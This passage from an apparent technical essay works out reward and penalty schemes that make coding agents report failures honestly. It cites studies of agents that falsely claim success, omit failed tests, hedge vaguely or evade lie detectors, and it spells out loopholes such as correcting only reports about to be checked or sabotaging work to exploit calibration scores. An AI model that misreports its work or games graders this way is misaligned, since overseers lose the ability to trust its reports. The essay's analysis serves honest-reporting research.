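To lower v, the developer has to change what the grader gives credit for. A grader that scores its general impression will rate "the main problems are resolved" well, while one that credits only what a report establishes will give it very little. *ClaimDiff-RL* handles a similar problem in image captions by giving a neutral reward when the judge finds no differences to compare. Otherwise a caption could earn full marks because there was nothing to check. A report without checkable claims should likewise not count as perfectly accurate.

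### Paying for admissions without paying for failure

The reward for an admission has to stay below the reward for success, or the agent has no reason to finish the job. Suppose another attempt at the login fix would succeed 60% of the time and take effort worth 0.2 points. If the reward for an admission, a, is 0.5, success is worth 0.5 points more, so the attempt adds an average of 0.3 points, which is more than the effort. If a is 0.9, the attempt adds only 0.06 points, and the agent would do better to stop and admit failure.

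Yang and colleagues recommend scoring the report separately from the work. Tests would determine the task score regardless of what the agent wrote about them, and the report would be scored for accuracy. An accurate account of a failure would earn as many report points as an accurate account of a success, but success would still earn a higher total because of the task score. This works only if the grader can judge the work without relying on the report.

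How large a can safely be depends on the model. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, trained two small models on medical exam questions, with 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and a varying reward for "I don't know":

| Reward for "I don't know" | Granite-3.3-2B abstained | Qwen-3-4B abstained | Qwen-3-4B wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 7% | 6.5% | 33.3% |
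| 0 | 78% | 16% | 27.0% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 41% | 10.3% |

Granite stopped answering when abstaining earned 0.3 points, which was a sensible response to the reward. It initially got 47% of the questions right, so answering everything would have averaged about −0.06 points. Qwen started at 67.5%, so answering everything would have averaged 0.35, slightly more than abstaining. The researchers tested each model on only about 100 questions, so the percentages are rough.

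Those models could collect the reward by saying "I don't know" to anything. An admission is harder to abuse, because the grader can compare it with the log. The developer should reward only admissions that the log confirms, because otherwise an agent could earn 0.5 points every time by saying "I may have made some mistakes".

The developer also has to start rewarding admissions while the agent still sometimes admits failures. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on arithmetic puzzles and rewarded it only for solving them. Over 20 repeats of the same training, the share of puzzles solved stayed between 34% and 49%, but the share of failures that the model admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. In some experiments, rewarding admissions directly restored them. But in programming tasks, the reward had no effect once the model had stopped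 writing failure reports. It therefore makes sense to reward admissions from the start of training. The developer could also make this reward large at first and reduce it later, as Bottman and Oblomkov did with their reward for attempts.

Feng and colleagues also tried to preserve admissions without rewarding them. They penalized the model for drifting from its original behavior, but only on puzzles that it had attempted in the right format and failed. This method can only preserve admissions that the original model already makes. In 19 pairs of runs with a 7-billion-parameter model, false claims of success fell from 27% of failures to 14%, and silent endings fell from 21% to 2%. With a smaller model, the same penalty made the admission rate more consistent between runs but hardly changed its average, and the share of puzzles solved fell by 6 percentage points.

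### More checks and smaller penalties

A lie earns 1 − d(1 + λ) points on average, where d is the chance that the grader catches it and λ is the penalty if it does. If the grader catches every false claim instead of half of them, the developer can cut λ from 5 to 2 without changing either agent's choices. The grader then no longer rewards the lies it used to miss, and an agent loses 3 points instead of 6 when the grader wrongly rejects a true claim.

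Existing tools can achieve much of this for coding agents. Yang and colleagues' detector flagged 87% of unfaithful claims and wrongly flagged about 2.2% of faithful ones. The same model, when simply asked to look for unfaithful claims, flagged 60% of them and wrongly flagged 4.2% of faithful ones. With a detection rate of 0.87, a λ of about 2.5 deters lying as much as a λ of 5 does with a rate of 0.5.

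The extra checks should examine the program itself. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested whether models could judge if agents had completed their tasks. Confident closing messages misled the judges. On one set of tasks the agents wrote no closing message, and the best judge scored 0.54, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The judges tended to treat long, complicated sequences of actions as a sign of success, though the apps' databases recorded whether anything had changed.

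A check also has to test what the agent's report claims. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that had just submitted a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy". The service had passed a health check, but the version tested was an older one, and the new version had not yet started.

### Grading by what depends on the claim

Graded penalties give an agent that will lie anyway a reason to tell a smaller lie. But a small misstatement can do as much harm as a large one, so it is better to grade penalties by what someone would do after believing the claim.

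Two errors from Yang and colleagues' collection show the difference. One agent reported 14 outstanding tasks when there were 10. Another reported that its fix was already in a set of changes, but the project had accepted that set more than an hour before the fix existed. Anyone who believed the second report would have thought the fix was in place.

The developer of the coding agent could set λ at 1 for details that affect no decision and at 5 for test results. For claims about security or about what is running on the live site, the developer could keep λ at 5 and have the grader check every claim. If the grader caught half the lies of the first two kinds, the three kinds of lie would average 0, −2 and −5 points respectively. The agent would score higher with a vague report in all three cases, and it would lose the most points for the most serious lies.

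*Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) used a graded penalty to train a customer-support agent. The reward shrinks as the weighted total of an answer's violations grows, down to 0.4 of the full amount for the most severe. When this penalty replaced an earlier pass through a rulebook, the hallucination rate fell to 8.1%. The agent also answered more often, giving a text answer in 89.3% of conversations, up from 78.2%. The new penalty also covered more kinds of failure, including misunderstanding what the customer wanted, so grading may not account for all of the improvement.

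If a penalty depends on the share of an agent's claims that are false, the agent could reduce it by adding trivial truths. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), which describes a medical model, therefore weights claims by importance. It also makes the penalty milder when the model does worse on the task. That may suit a model still learning medicine, but it would be a mistake for work reports, because an agent that had failed its task would face the smallest penalty for lying about it.

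### Corrections before discovery

An agent may discover that its report was wrong after sending it. With λ at 5 and d at 0.5, keeping quiet averages −2 points. If a correction brought the full penalty, the agent would get −5, so it would keep quiet. A correction therefore has to carry a smaller penalty than discovery, which is also why the FAA waives fines for pilots who report themselves.

A correction should still earn less than an immediate admission. Suppose it earns the 0.5 for an admission minus a penalty of 0.2. If the grader checks half of all reports and the agent can tell when a check is coming, the agent can claim success every time and correct only the reports about to be checked. This would average 0.65 points on failed jobs, compared with 0.5 for admitting each failure at once. With a penalty of 0.6, the same strategy averages 0.45, so admitting failures at once is better. A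 correction then leaves the agent with −0.1, which is still much better than −2.

Yang and colleagues suggest that an agent correcting itself should name the claim it is withdrawing, keep whatever the records still support and say what remains to be done. The developer could apply the lower penalty only to corrections that meet these conditions, so "some of my earlier statements may have been inaccurate" would not qualify.

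### Required fields

The agent can still leave the failed test out of its report. A form with required fields makes that omission checkable. The fields could cover how many tests the program has, how many the agent ran and skipped, how many passed and failed, what the agent deleted, and what it did not verify. If the agent enters "0 failed", the grader can check the log and see that the entry is false. If the agent leaves the field blank, the grader can score the blank below an admission.

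The form also needs an honest option for an agent that has no results, such as "not run, because the server was down". If the log shows that the agent could have run the tests, "not run" should earn less than a reported failure. Otherwise the agent could avoid reporting a failure by not running the tests.

*CodeActionBench* (2026), a test in which agents write code to control robots, asks each agent to finish with a report and a yes-or-no claim of success. An independent program checks the outcome. The benchmark counts false claims of success, false claims of failure and missing claims separately. Three agents made 75 attempts each:

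| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes correctly reported | 54 of 55 | 36 of 37 | 30 of 34 |
| Failures correctly reported | 14 of 20 | 14 of 38 | 12 of 41 |

The agents reported nearly all of their successes but only 29–70% of their failures. A required field evidently isn't enough to make an agent honest, but it gives the grader something definite to reward or penalize.

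A field for test results is useful only if the reader knows what the results apply to. Yang and colleagues propose that an agent claiming to have completed a task should state the version it tested, the conditions, the supporting record and what remains unverified. In one of their cases, an agent started a plugin in 19 milliseconds using a stand-in for the real application, then assured the user that it would start normally. The plugin hung on the user's next attempt. A faithful report would have described the test with the stand-in and said that nobody had yet tried the plugin in the real application.

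The agent may also fill in the form's fields truthfully and make its false claims in the free text instead, much as Ecuadorian firms moved theirs to another line of the tax return. The grader should therefore check the free text against the fields and the log, and give no credit for excuses that neither of them supports.

### Grading by stated confidence

An agent can look up how many tests failed, but whether its fix will work on the live site is a prediction. The developer can ask for a probability with each prediction, and let the penalty depend on how confident the agent was. The Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting, does this. If the agent's stated confidence is c, and y is 1 for a claim that turns out true and 0 for one that turns out false, the penalty is:

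(c − y)²

A wrong claim costs 0.36 at 60% confidence and 0.98 at 99%. The logarithmic score, a common alternative, charges −ln(c) for a true claim and −ln(1 − c) for a false one:

| Stated confidence | Brier, true claim | Brier, false claim | Logarithmic, true claim | Logarithmic, false claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.92 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 2.30 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 4.61 |
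| 99.9% | 0.000001 | 0.998 | 0.001 | 6.91 |

Under either rule, the agent does best by stating its true confidence. For the Brier score, suppose that a claim is true with probability p. The average penalty is then:

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = p(1 − p) + (c − p)²

The agent's choice of c affects only the last term, which is zero when c equals p. If 70% of an agent's predictions come true, it loses an average of 0.21 points per prediction by saying 70%, 0.25 by saying 50% and 0.29 by saying 99%.

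The Brier score alone would also reward sabotage, because an agent that deliberately broke the program and stated 0% confidence in its fix would lose no points. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) avoids this with a method called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), which adds 1 point for a correct answer. An agent that states its true confidence then averages p² points, where p is its chance of being correct, so better work always earns more.

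The logarithmic score doesn't combine as well with a reward for correct answers. An agent that was 50% sure of its best answer would average 0.5 points for correctness and lose 0.69 to the penalty. It could do better by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating 0% confidence, which scores 0. This is true whenever the agent is less than about 65% sure. The penalty for a confident mistake also has no upper limit, so an agent would lose almost 7 points from a single false alarm on a claim it made with 99.9% confidence.

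A very harsh Brier penalty causes the same problem. If the developer multiplied the penalty by 5 and left the reward for a correct answer at 1, an agent less than 80% sure of its work would score below 0 on average, so deliberate failure would again score higher. A developer who wants to punish overconfidence more must also raise the reward for success.

Che and colleagues recommend making the reward for a correct answer larger than 1, even with the ordinary Brier penalty. With a reward of 1, a model that is nearly always wrong gains almost no reward from a slight improvement. With a reward of 2, accuracy rose from 43% to 69% in their 1.5-billion-parameter model, and its average Brier penalty fell from 0.27 to 0.22. But they read the model's confidence from its internal activity, so the result doesn't show that a model would state its confidence accurately.

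Damani and colleagues used a method called RLCR to train a model to state its confidence in words. They gave Qwen2.5-7B questions that required facts from two paragraphs, and removed one or both paragraphs from two-thirds of the examples. Calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, was 0.37 after ordinary training and 0.03 after RLCR. Accuracy was about the same, at 63.0% and 62.1%. On six unrelated sets of questions, calibration error fell from 0.46 with ordinary training to 0.21 with RLCR. This is a large improvement, but a gap of 21 percentage points would still mislead readers, so the developer needs to measure calibration on the kind of work the agent does.

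Some claims in a report deserve more confidence than others. *LoVeC* (2025) trains models to attach a score from 0 to 10 to each statement in a long answer. It uses a logarithmic reward, on the grounds that this suits uses where mistakes have serious consequences. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps the reward from RLCR but also uses the confidence a model expresses while reasoning.

Both scores assume the grader learns whether each claim was true. Suppose 70% of an agent's predictions are true, but the grader marks half of the false ones as true. The agent will appear to be right 85% of the time, so it will score best by stating 85% confidence, and training will make it overconfident. To avoid this, the developer can choose some predictions at random, check them thoroughly and score only those.

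### Filler, honest doubt and false alarms

Rewarding detail invites filler, such as the facts about soil in a biography of a garden designer. This schedule gives points for each required field only once, so further true sentences about the tests earn nothing. Points for admissions need a similar limit. If each admission earned 0.5 points, the agent could report a single failure as five, or leave easy bugs in the program to confess to them.

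A low v could penalize honest doubt if the grader counted "I am 70% sure that the fix works" or "I could not run the tests because the server was down" as vague. Yang and colleagues suggest comparing an overstated report, a faithful one and an over-hedged one about the same work. In their example, an agent claimed it had added explanatory pop-ups in seven places, but one of them, a button, still had none. A faithful report lists the places the agent did change and flags the button, while an over-hedged one withdraws the entire claim. All three reports should get the same task score, and the faithful one should get the highest report score. A developer can run this test on the grader before training.

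Grading also leaves small lies cheap. To keep an admission more profitable than a lie, the penalty has to satisfy:

λ > (1 − a)/d − 1

With a and d both at 0.5, any positive penalty is enough, so a λ of 1 is safe for minor claims. If the grader catches only one lie in ten, as with the false claim to have read through the login code, λ must exceed 4. Instead of raising the penalty, the developer can give credit for such claims only if the agent supplies evidence, so that the agent gains nothing by lying.

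False alarms are harder to eliminate. With the 2.2% error rate of Yang and colleagues' detector, a report containing ten true claims has about a 20% chance of at least one false alarm, if the errors are independent. In one case, an agent said that installing software had created a file. The log recorded that the file was missing beforehand and that the installation succeeded, but the detector flagged the claim because the agent never looked for the file afterwards. The developer could reserve large penalties for claims that two checks both flag. If their errors were independent, this would cut the false-alarm rate to about 0.05% and the detection rate to 76%. Two copies of the same model would probably make many of the same errors, so at least one check should be of another kind, such as rerunning the tests.

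Using a detector in training may also teach the agent to avoid detection. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, found that training against a lie detector produced honest models under some conditions and evasive ones under others. The developer should therefore keep some checks out of training and use them only to measure the result.

### Measuring drift toward vagueness and silence

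Suppose a developer raises λ and compares 100 reports from before the change with 100 from after it. Every report follows a job in which the log shows one failure:

| What the report does with the failure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Admits it | 40 | 42 |
| Falsely claims success | 40 | 8 |
| Uses a vague claim | 10 | 30 |
| Leaves it out | 10 | 20 |

The false claims have fallen by four-fifths, but the developer learns about only two more failures than before.

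To count omissions, the developer can use a program that lists the logged events a report should mention, such as failed tests, deleted files and skipped steps, and then looks for each one in the report. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (Parikh, 2026) compared coding agents' final messages with their command logs in a similar way, using 14 combinations of agent software and model with 18 runs of each. It counted runs in which the agent claimed that tests had passed without running any, ran a destructive command without mentioning it, or edited files and then said almost nothing. Google's Gemini CLI did one of these things in five runs and Anthropic's Claude Code in two, while most of the others never did. The metered runs cost about $2 per combination, so a developer could repeat such a test after every change to the reward.

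If an agent shifts to vague language, the share of its claims that can be checked should fall. The developer also needs to track the number of checkable claims per report, because an agent that omits half of its claims of every kind leaves the share unchanged. The developer should count claims in required fields separately from those in free text, because the required fields will keep both figures high even if the free text becomes vague.

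One training run at each penalty is not enough. In Feng and colleagues' experiment, the admission rate had a standard deviation of about 19 percentage points across repeats of the same training, so two single runs with different penalties could easily differ by 27 points by chance. With ten runs at each penalty, the averages would typically differ by about 8 points by chance. If vague claims and omissions still rise after repeated runs, the developer should check the false-alarm rate and adjust v and a before raising λ again.
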